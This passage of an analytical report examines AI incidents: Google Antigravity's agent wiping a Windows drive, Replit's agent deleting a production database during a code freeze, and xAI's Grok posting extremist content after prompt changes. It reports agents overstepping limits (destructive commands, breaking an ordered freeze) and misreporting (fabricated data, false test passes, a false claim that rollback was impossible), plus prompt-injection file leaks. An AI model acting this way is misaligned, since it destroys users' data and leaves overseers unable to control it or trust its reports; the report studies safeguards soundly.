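| Terminal commands | The agent decides which are safe to run without asking | Google recommends that the agent ask first |
| Files outside the project folder | Open to the agent | Closed unless the user opens them |
| Running commands without approval | Available as "Turbo" | Available as "Always Proceed", which Google labels "high autonomy, high risk" |

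In version 1.0.9 of the terminal program, Google also made the permission checks stricter for PowerShell scripts and for commands that the program cannot parse. The settings shown in Google's tutorial have the agent request review before it uses a tool, and they block its access to files outside the project folder.

These changes fit a norm of asking before acting, but Google had another reason to make them besides the deletion. Within weeks of the launch, security researchers had shown that attackers could use prompt injection to make the agent leak private files, and an agent that asks first is harder to exploit. In *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a forum reply that seems to come from Google's support staff describes some confirmations added in June 2026 as "agent security fixes". The documented reason for them, as for the Gemini CLI patch of July 2025,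 is protection against attackers.

Google's sandbox for terminal commands would have protected users more directly. DeepakNess noted in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that it came first to macOS and that users had to switch it on. The initial release therefore didn't help anyone on Windows, where both of the reported drive deletions happened.

*CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's forum, dates the second deletion to 21 July 2026. The user was running an automated job to download scientific journals. After a minor error, they told the agent to stop, "delete the local working folders created in this session", and start again. The agent instead deleted most of the C: drive, including parts of Windows. The user posted a message in which the agent gave the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. A lone backslash means the top of whichever drive the command is running on.

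This is one person's report, and its details change. The user first wrote that decades of files were unrecoverable, and later that most were safe because they had been synced to the cloud. They blamed a default that let the agent run commands unsupervised, but also wrote that the tool frequently asked for permission and that they had got used to granting it. Other users replied that anyone who gives an agent full access must take responsibility for the result. None of the replies can be identified as coming from Google.

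The report is more troubling for Google if the agent was asking for permission, because the safer setting would have been on and still failed. It would have failed because a person who has approved a hundred harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely, and anyone who did read it would have needed to know what a lone backslash means.

A harness could block deletion of the top level of a drive without relying on the model's judgment or the user's attention. The July report suggests that, eight months after Tassos lost his files, Antigravity either had no such block or had one that covered `d:\` but not a bare backslash. Google has kept adding permission controls. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* lists a new menu for choosing permissions on 12 October and, on 9 November, a request for approval before the agent's browser downloads a file.

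## Replit's agent deletes a production database, July 2025

Replit's customers describe an app in plain words in a browser, and the company's agent writes it, stores its data and puts it online. Because Replit runs the database and the hosting as well as the harness, it could change much more after an accident than Google could on a user's own Windows computer. Replit also had a promise to live up to, since its website billed the product as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

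Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, tried the agent for twelve days that July and posted about it almost daily. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site. He loved it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and was not "even mad about it".

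### The freeze and the deletion

By 17 July, Lemkin was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports and misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works. The agent had also built a fake parallel algorithm to make the app seem to work, according to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*.

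He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that his written directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". A second rule required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his production database, which holds an app's live data. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Bytebase's *How to Prevent AI Agent from Dropping Your Production Database* identifies the command as `db:push`, which changes a database's structure to match the code and can delete whole tables. By the agent's count, it had wiped records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

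The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that he had tried a rollback anyway and it had worked. The next day he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

Nearly all of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. According to The Stack, "production" is a grand word for a quickly built pet project. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he later described it as a demo app, though one with real data, on which he lost about 100 hours of work.

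SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters against breaking the freeze, a detail that is often repeated. But in The Register's report, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings just after complaining that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been talking about invented data. Replit's chief executive did confirm the deletion itself.

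### Masad's reply, item by item

Amjad Masad answered on X on 20 July, a Sunday. His reply had six parts, and they would serve quite different rules:

| What Masad wrote | Rule for the agent that it would serve | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" | Do not destroy live data while developing an app | Nothing yet, since this is only a statement |
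| Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically | The same | Permissions in the database |
| Replit had backups, with a one-click restore | None, since it assumes that the agent will make mistakes | The user knowing that the feature exists |
| The agent had lacked the right internal documents, and a fix was on its way | Tell users correctly what the product can do | The model consulting the documents |
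| A planning or chat-only mode was in the works | Do not act yet | How Replit builds the mode |
| Replit would refund Lemkin and conduct a post-mortem (an analysis of what went wrong) | None | Replit keeping its word |

Masad was mostly describing an existing Replit feature, though some news reports listed improved restoration among the new safeguards. Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, had explained before the deletion how a Replit rollback restored code and data together. Replit's quick-start guide also covered rollbacks.

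The refund cost Replit little. Lemkin expected to spend about $8,000 a month, or about $3,200 for twelve days, and he estimated that Replit was taking in over $100 million a year. His post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, so a wish for goodwill alone could explain the refund.

A company spokesperson was a little more defensive, saying in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces that isolating the databases "has always been possible" and that Replit would now take "a more active role" in it. Replit began its announcement of the feature, which the aggregator PulseAugur quotes, by saying that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live data. Presumably a customer could have connected a second database by hand, but few of the non-programmers Replit was trying to attract would have known to do so. Lemkin wrote that it had never occurred to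 him that the development and live databases were the same.

### Telling an agent to stop, and stopping it

Lemkin's freeze was only text for the model to read, and apparently nothing in the harness checked the model's commands against it. Repeating the order in capitals may have made the model more likely to follow it, but it did not add such a check.

With separate databases, protecting the live data no longer depends on the model following instructions. If the agent again got an empty result and ran `db:push` against the live data, the command would fail because the agent's login doesn't have write access there. This would be true whether the model forgot the freeze, misread it or never received it.

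Bytebase argues the same about Lemkin's rule that the agent show all changes first, which "should have been enforced by the tool, not requested of the model". Prisma's *Stop Your AI Agent Dropping Your Database* describes a more drastic step. The company left any command that resets a database out of its own product, so users are never asked to approve a reset and can't approve one by mistake. Both companies sell database tools and have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless.

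A technical restriction has the opposite weakness because it covers only what somebody foresaw. Lemkin had forbidden all changes without permission, including changes to code and test data. Separate databases, the first fix on Masad's list, protect the live records but still let the agent rewrite the frozen code. They would have saved the data without making the agent more obedient. The fix is good evidence that Replit wanted to protect live data, but we can infer little from it about how Replit wanted the agent to treat an order.

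Planning mode comes closer to the freeze that was ordered, provided that the harness enforces it, as Gemini CLI's does in plan mode. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The doubt had some basis, because a freeze normally applies to everyone on a project until somebody lifts it, while planning mode applies to one agent, and only after the user has found the setting. A user who types "freeze" in the ordinary mode still relies on the model to obey.

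### What Replit shipped

Replit first released **separate development and production databases**, on the Monday after Masad's post, according to the developer-tools company Tessl. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that the feature was in beta for new apps and that developers had to move changes into production themselves.

This fix was still in place in December 2026. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the data reach production when the user publishes the app, and Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. Data could still be lost if an agent deleted a column in the development database and a hurried user approved the same deletion in production, but both would have to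 make a mistake.

Replit took much longer to fix one problem. On its older infrastructure, an original app, its copy and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit made its newer infrastructure the default for new apps in December 2025, according to its *December 05, 2025* (2025), but didn't shut down the shared databases until 8 June 2026.

Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could now draw on the full product documentation, though access doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In the forum thread *Agent doesn't know about Replit*, a new user reports paying $9 for clarifying questions before working out how to republish an app, because the agent seemed not to know the current layout.

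Restoring a database has become more complicated. The quick-start guide of July 2025 described a rollback that also reversed database changes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, from 2026, a rollback does not change the database unless the user ticks a box, and ticking it restores only the development copy. Production needs a separate procedure. This change probably follows from the first fix, since rolling back live data along with the code would erase whatever an app's customers had entered in the meantime. Someone who lost production data today would need more than the one click Masad described.

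**Planning mode** took almost seven weeks to arrive. Replit (2025) released it on 5 September as a way to ask questions and draw up a task list before building. Replit promised in *Plan Mode* that the mode would not modify the project's code or data, and the agent began to build only when the user clicked a button to approve the plan.

The mode did not always work. Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026) lists a fix for a fault in which the product "silently ignored" a user who switched the mode on after the first message. Lemkin declared his freeze in the middle of a conversation, as most users probably would, so the mode had been failing in the case most like his. Replit did not say how long the fault had lasted. A user in the thread *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI* also complained that the agent was making changes in plan mode. That may have been the same fault, or the user may have misread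 the switch, which others in the thread found unclear.

Replit later dropped the separate mode. Its *Plan vs. Build Mode* still described a Plan switch in June 2026, but by November its *Plan vs Build Mode* told users to ask for a plan in plain language, and to say explicitly if they did not want the agent to carry it out. "Do not act yet" is thus an instruction to the model again, as it was when Lemkin typed it. Replit may still block edits in the harness after a user asks for a plan, though it mentions no such block. It may also have judged that the models of late 2026 follow this instruction well enough.

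**The post-mortem** that Masad promised to conduct does not seem to have been published, though he had not quite promised to publish it. The nearest substitutes are his interview with Fast Company and a short post on Replit's blog. The interview's opening, which the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces, calls the event "not a catastrophic software failure" and says that Replit was able to recover the data. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* summarizes Replit's post, which presents rollback, separate databases and better use of documentation as new features. A post-mortem could have established what was in the agent's context when it ran the command, including whether the instruction to freeze changes was still there.

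### No fix for the false reports

Lemkin complained as bitterly about the agent's false reports as about the deletion. Masad addressed one of them, the claim that a rollback was impossible, and attributed it to a lack of information. This is plausible, because a model without the relevant documentation may guess. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

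Missing documentation can't explain the agent's misleading statements. By Lemkin's account, it told him that tests had passed when they had not, and an agent does not need Replit's manual to report accurately whether it ran a test and what the result was. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology, which went to the Replit team. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes him as saying that the letter was "full of half truths" and left out the worst facts. Replit therefore had an example of the problem, but Masad's list contains nothing about it.

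The omission is only weak evidence that Replit tolerated false reports. Engineers could start on an obvious fix for the deletion over a weekend, but no setting makes a model truthful, and the tendency to report falsely may have come largely from models that Anthropic had trained. Some of the fabrication was also an ordinary practice taken too far. An agent building a contacts page will often fill it with made-up people so that there is something to display, which is harmless unless the user has forbidden it or believes the people are real.

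Replit now says in its general documentation that its agent regularly tests its own work. If ordinary software runs those tests and shows the user the results, the model has less opportunity to misreport them. Replit does not connect this practice to Lemkin's complaint.

### Did Replit expect its agent to obey a freeze?

Masad's reply can support the view that Replit had always wanted its agent to respect a freeze and had failed to enforce it. He wrote that the company had heard the "code freeze" pain "loud and clear", and Replit shipped a planning mode within weeks. Replit had also been worried about destructive agents before the Lemkin incident. According to Plushcap, it announced in a post on safe vibe coding, apparently from May 2025, that it was isolating the agent at the operating-system level to keep it from accidentally erasing key files.

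On the other view, Replit had no norm about freezes until a customer with a large audience demanded one. Lemkin found no way to enforce a freeze in the product. Masad called it unacceptable that an agent in development had deleted production data, and he could have written the same sentence if Lemkin had never declared a freeze. He brings up the freeze later, as a customer's "pain", and responds with a new feature. He does not say that the agent should have obeyed. It is also unclear whether the feature was a response to Lemkin. Anthropic had added a plan mode to its coding agent Claude Code in June 2025, as Tessl points out, and another coding assistant had followed, so Replit might have built one anyway.

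The wording favors the second view, but only for freezes as a special kind of order. Replit almost certainly cared whether its agent did as users asked, since that is what it was selling, but it probably took obedience for granted and had not worked out how long an order lasts. If a user declares a freeze in the evening and asks the next morning why the contacts page is empty, the agent could explain the fault and wait, or it could treat the new message as a request for a repair. Google's rule for Gemini CLI, which came half a year later, would treat the message as a question. Without Lemkin's prompts, nobody outside Replit can tell whether his agent faced a choice like this or ignored a clear order.

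## Grok's unauthorized prompt changes, February and May 2025

Gemini CLI and Replit's agent did damage that nobody is known to have asked for. Grok, by contrast, twice embarrassed Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot, in early 2025 by roughly following instructions in its system prompt. Both times, xAI said that someone had added the instructions without permission.

### A chatbot that answers in public

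Grok is available as a chatbot and also has an account on X, the social network Musk owns. When a user tags the account in a post, it replies publicly underneath. The account and the chatbot have separate system prompts.

Someone with access can change a few lines of that prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the new wording then applies to every reply. Unlike answers in a private chat, Grok's replies on X appear publicly under other people's posts, so a bad instruction also affects readers who never asked it anything.

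xAI is aware of the difference. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) warns that any political bias in the model could "alter the shape of public discourse" because Grok runs on X. The company also sees an advantage in the exposure. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) describes Grok as open to public scrutiny on X and says that it monitors those exchanges so that it can respond quickly. In both of the incidents below, however, users noticed the problem before xAI did.

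### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. The following weekend, people who asked it who spread the most misinformation on X found an odd instruction in its "Think" mode, which displays the model's reasoning. As iphonewalle's *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) recounts, Grok's reasoning mentioned an order to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok's system prompt was not secret at the time, so users could check the wording.

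Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who ran its engineering, confirmed on X that the line was real. He explained that an employee had thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

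He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). According to the same report, xAI's review process missed the change before a larger update went live. If so, at least one reviewer had a chance to object, and the newcomer who failed to ask was not solely at fault.

A few days earlier, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's instructions in another way that affected the same two men. Users had got Grok to name Trump or Musk as deserving the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI added a line that stopped Grok from commenting on who deserves the death penalty. So the company was willing to steer Grok away from a damaging answer about Musk and Trump. The line it added applied no matter whom Grok might name, whereas the one it disowned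 hid evidence about these two men in particular. xAI may have been relying on a distinction like this, but it never stated one.

The reversal worked at first. Nolan reports that when Fortune asked Grok the question, it replied, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". In April, The Decoder asked again who was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that it was hard to say, and rephrasing the question made no difference. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed.

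The Decoder suspected a deliberate change made by means other than the system prompt. Routine retraining or different search results might also explain the shift. Whatever the cause, Grok's answer in April was close to what the February line would have produced, but no line in the prompt accounted for it.

### May: South Africa under unrelated posts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that people had asked about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary, and a wrestling match. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer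 about murdered farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained, Grok apologized, then brought up South Africa again.

Grok's explanations contradicted each other. It told some users it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. In *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, the newsletter The Batch quotes a fuller version of the first explanation, in which the prompt required this perspective in Grok's responses "even if the query is unrelated". That wording would explain the replies well, but it comes from Grok, and The Batch warns readers not to rely on it.

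xAI issued a statement on 16 May. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's "internal policies and core values". Whoever made the edit had got around the existing review process. xAI had restored the earlier prompt, and it announced three measures:

| Measure | Would it have stopped the May edit? | What outsiders can check |
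|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public can comment on every change | No, since a person who evades review is unlikely to post the edit for comment | The text that xAI posts, though not whether Grok is running on it |
| Add checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Yes, if nobody could get around the new checks and the reviewer objected | Nothing |
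| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | No, though it might have ended the replies sooner | Roughly how long bad replies continue |

### The rule about content

The measures mostly govern who may change the prompt and how soon xAI finds out about a bad change. They do not specify what a prompt may contain. Reviewers need a standard for rejecting a line, and a monitoring team needs one for recognizing a bad reply. Presumably both would find it in the "internal policies" that xAI cited but did not publish. The February line had reportedly already gone through a review, so review is not enough without a standard to apply.

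xAI came closest to stating a rule for Grok's conduct when it described the violation. As an instruction, that description would be roughly "do not push a set answer on a political topic," but its scope is unclear. xAI itself added the death-penalty line, which also gave Grok a set response to a political question, namely a refusal. Perhaps the company objects only when Grok takes a side, when it raises a subject nobody asked about, or when nobody senior has approved the line. The May edit apparently did all three, so xAI's reaction to it can't show which of them mattered.

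Some evidence outside the statement suggests that xAI had unpublished rules about political content and that these rules were not simply neutral. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider, in which xAI instructed the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

Three months later, xAI published a test that implies a different kind of rule, presumably that Grok should be even-handed. xAI's model card for Grok 4 describes pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A second model scored how differently Grok treated the two questions, from 0 for no bias to 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. The test would not detect a model that brings up South Africa when asked about baseball.

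xAI did not connect the test to the May incident, and it did not keep reporting the results. No political bias score appears in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) or xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The company may still run the test privately.

### What "unauthorized" concedes and what it shields

xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of its own prompt, when it could have blamed the unpredictability of language models or mischievous users. It also admitted that someone had got around its controls, three months after Babuschkin responded to the first incident by saying that "the system is working as it should". A company that only wanted to protect its reputation might have admitted less, which is a reason to believe the core of the account.

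Calling the change "unauthorized" also faults how the line was added rather than what it said. If a manager had approved the same line, it would have been authorized, and readers of the statement can't be sure that xAI would have objected. The mention of "core values" suggests that it would have, but those values are unpublished too.

xAI did not name the person responsible or, as Engadget notes, say what had happened to them. Nor did it explain how anyone without authorization had such extensive access to the prompt, a gap that heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. These omissions might be unremarkable at another company, since employers seldom name staff they have disciplined. Here they matter more because Musk had himself repeatedly promoted claims of white genocide. An employee who hoped to please him, an employee who hoped to embarrass him, and an order from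 above that the company later disowned would all have left outsiders with the same evidence. Nothing public settles which it was.

Outsiders could check more in February than in May:

- **In February** they could read the offending line for themselves, and could ask Grok the same question again once it was gone. They had only Babuschkin's word for who had written it.
- **In May** they saw the replies, some of which X seems to have deleted afterwards. They know the wording of the edit only from Grok. The GitHub repository opened after xAI had restored the old prompt, so its history doesn't record the change that led xAI to create it.

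A reply about the Holocaust shows why the missing text matters. On 15 May, Grok questioned the accepted figure of six million Jewish dead and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. According to The Decoder, xAI had not said by 19 May whether the reply was related to the unauthorized change, but The Batch reports that the company attributed it to that change.

The Decoder suggests that the edit not only directed Grok to "a specific response" on one topic but also contained a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, which Grok then applied to the Holocaust. Anyone could have checked this quickly with the text of the edit.

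### What the first published prompts said

On 16 May xAI posted the prompts for the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, the button on X that explains posts, and the account that replies to users. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) reproduces them in Chinese. The chat assistant's prompt opens with a list of what Grok can do: analyze profiles and posts on X, read uploaded files, search the web, and remember earlier conversations.

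heise online judged the prompts to be essentially technical and found no sign of political influence. They were not purely technical, though. One instruction told Grok that it is "extremely skeptical", as techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports. An approved prompt that encourages general skepticism might have contributed to the Holocaust reply, with or without the unauthorized edit.

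The files are also templates, which software fills in before the model receives them. The software leaves out the passage about web search, for instance, if a setting disables search. A reader on GitHub can therefore see what xAI might tell Grok but not which settings were on.

The prompt is only one way to control the model, as the softened answers in April had suggested. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other methods of control too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The company describes some of them in its model cards, including training methods and filters that block certain requests, but too generally to reveal a change like the one The Decoder suspected.

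Anthropic's archive of published prompts goes back to 2024, so Neowin (2025) was wrong to call xAI's publication of Grok's prompts a first for a frontier AI company. xAI still went further than most of its competitors, and it presented the step as a way to earn trust in Grok.

### Whether xAI kept the prompts up to date

xAI had committed to updating the repository regularly, and for some months it did post new material there. By November 2025 the collection also covered Grok 4 and the text that xAI inserts ahead of outside developers' own prompts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

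xAI's published prompt history soon had gaps. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on prompt lines that did not appear in it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison concluded that updating the repository by hand was "clearly not adequate" and urged xAI to automate it. He also reproduced a post that Babuschkin had written and since deleted, explaining that xAI left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see" what it asks Grok to do.

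Other prompts reached the public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for a romantic companion, a therapist and a character meant to convince users of conspiracy theories. None of these personas is on the institute's list of what the repository held that November.

xAI's original promise included public comments, but the company seems to have paid them little attention. In late October 2025, its GitHub page showed 46 open issues and 25 proposed changes for the repository, which xAI had last updated on 2 September.

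xAI's repository of published prompts has no known updates after December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a tracker's page from the end of May 2026, dates the last change to six months earlier and marks the project as inactive. By April 2026, xAI had put a new model, Grok 4.20, into its consumer apps. xAI had probably stopped publishing the prompts it used by then, though the new model may have run on one already published. xAI's GitHub page still listed the repository in September 2026.

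The commitment disappeared from the company's documents at about the same time. In August 2025, the product transparency section of xAI's card for Grok 4 stated that xAI publishes the prompts of its consumer products. The card for Grok 4.1, three months later, kept a transparency section but dropped that statement, and the cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 don't mention publishing prompts either. The December 2025 framework lists things that xAI may publish, such as benchmark results and staff surveys, but not prompts.

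In April 2026, Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely the year before, so he had probably stopped counting it.

xAI never announced that it was withdrawing the promise, and the lapse has an innocent explanation, since engineers who must copy a file by hand after every release will sooner or later stop. But automatic publication, as Willison had proposed, would have removed that chore, and a company that thought users were entitled to see the prompt had good reason to set it up. The record fits better with publication as a way to repair trust after a scandal.

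xAI used the same remedy again in July 2026, when users discovered that its coding agent, Grok Build, could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's servers. Within about a day it had disabled the feature and released the program's entire source code, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*.

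## Grok's antisemitic posts and xAI's account of the cause, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. Four days later xAI apologized, quoted the instructions it held responsible and described the harm they had done. This explanation comes close to a published order of priorities for Grok. Reporters had blamed different instructions, which xAI had added to Grok's public prompt two days before the posts. xAI removed the most conspicuous of these and then put it back.

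### The sequence of events

The times below are Pacific.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 4–6 July | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds new lines to Grok's public prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update adds a set of old instructions to what the X account's model receives |
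| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler, and xAI disables the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m. |
| 9 July | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| By 11 July | xAI removes the line about "politically incorrect" claims from Grok 3's prompt |
| 12 July | xAI apologizes and blames the old instructions |
| 13 July | xAI writes in a published prompt that Grok should not take its opinions from Musk |
| 15 July | xAI announces further fixes to Grok 4, and by one account restores the "politically incorrect" line |

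The Verge described Grok's new public instructions in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the programmer Lucas Hansen dated the change to Monday 7 July rather than Sunday. He considered the wording more aggressive than an earlier instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream media.

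The worst posts came after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to left-wing activism, using a phrase from an antisemitic meme. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that a user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective.

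Over the next four days, the public heard several explanations that are hard to reconcile. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account called its posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". The model probably generated that explanation itself. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that about an hour later the account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a filter in the harness. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

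The detailed explanation of 12 July also came from the Grok account. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) treats it as an official company statement. This seems right, because the explanation describes internal tests and code changes that the model would have had no access to.

### The three lines xAI blamed

A Dutch-language site, *Groks instructies*, has nearly the full text of xAI's explanation. xAI attributed the posts to an update "upstream" of the Grok account, meaning in the harness, the software that handles material before it reaches the model. The update brought back eleven deprecated instructions, which had been retired but were still in the code, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

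To find out which of the eleven mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove part of a system and see whether its behavior changes. Suppose Grok praises Hitler in reply to a certain thread when all eleven lines are present. If it stops when engineers remove the line about tone, and starts again when they put the line back, then that line helps to cause the praise. xAI named three lines as responsible:

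| Instruction | Harm that xAI described | What xAI implies should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | It could express "unethical or controversial opinions" to engage the user | Its core values |
| Grok should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them | It followed earlier posts in the thread, however unsavory, and reinforced any hate speech there | A responsible answer, or a refusal |
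| Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" | It ignored its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging | Its core values |

xAI tied only the harm from following earlier posts to a single line, the one about tone. It attributed the others to all three lines together, so the table pairs them by content.

xAI's explanation makes it fairly clear that Grok's core values should outrank both keeping the user engaged and matching the user's tone. If a thread is full of slurs and somebody asks Grok to add a joke about the target, the instruction to match tone favors joining in, but the explanation implies that Grok should answer decently or refuse. It does not settle what Grok should do when engaging a user conflicts with matching the user's tone. xAI had not given up on either aim, and still wanted replies to be "truthful, helpful, fun, and consistent".

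xAI did not list the core values. One of the old instructions mentions "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", but neither of these is an obvious rule against hatred. When xAI objected to "unethical" opinions, it was relying on some further value that it had not written down publicly.

One of the eight lines that xAI did not blame told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically outspoken. Another called Grok "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Similar wording appeared in the prompts that xAI had approved and published in May. xAI's findings therefore gave it a reason to remove the instructions that let hostile users direct Grok, but not to abandon the combative outlook it wanted Grok to have.

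The explanation also shows a gap in the prompt reviews xAI had promised in May, because this time the instructions came through a code update. xAI described the tests it normally runs before a release but did not say whether this update had gone through them. It noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the account that afternoon, at least three hours later. It then promised more monitoring and more checks before release.

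### Old instructions or new ones

Many observers had already settled on another cause. NPR traced the behavior to the public prompt lines of 6 July. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", a flood of such posts will follow. Simon Willison also suspected those lines at first. After the apology, he noted that the line about offending people was missing from the published prompts.

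The old instructions' overlap with the May prompt suggests that they were real, and xAI could have retired them before it began publishing prompts. But outsiders have only xAI's word for when it wrote them, when it retired them and how they came back.

One experiment would separate the explanations. Engineers would give the same model the threads that set Grok off, under four combinations of instructions:

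| Instructions given to the model | If the old lines caused the posts | If the new public lines did | If it took both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new | Extremist replies | Extremist replies | Extremist replies |
| Old only | Extremist replies | Normal replies | Normal replies |
| New only | Normal replies | Extremist replies | Normal replies |
| Neither | Normal replies | Normal replies | Normal replies |

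If the model itself were at fault, extremist replies would turn up in all four rows.

xAI's tests may not have covered every row. It reported deleting the old instructions and confirming, with simulated threads, that the problem was gone. But it also took out the "politically incorrect" line at around that time, so it may have compared the first row with the last, which doesn't separate the explanations. Even a careful ablation can mislead if it takes both sets of lines to produce the behavior. Removing either set would then stop it, and a company that only tried removing the old lines would blame only those. xAI published no scores and did not say whether it had tested the new lines.

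For about 31 hours, between the prompt change and the code update, Grok had the new public lines without the old ones, which roughly matches the "new only" row. Users complained in that period that Grok had moved to the right, but the posts praising Hitler date from 8 July, after the code update. This timing is the best evidence for xAI's account. An hourly count of extremist replies would be better, but X deleted many of the posts, so probably only xAI and X could produce one.

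The New York Times later tested the public lines on their own. Its reporters gave Grok the prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt of 16 May, but with the prompt of 6 July it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. So the public lines could tilt Grok's politics without the old ones. The test can't show how Grok would have replied to a thread full of abuse, because the survey questions were not part of one.

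Other evidence counts against xAI's explanation. Grok had said that Jewish executives dominated the major Hollywood studios, and linked this to "progressive ideologies", before both the new lines and the code update. Those replies were milder than what followed, but something had already gone wrong. The Verge noted that xAI might have made other changes it did not publish. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which an instruction to match the user's tone does not explain well.

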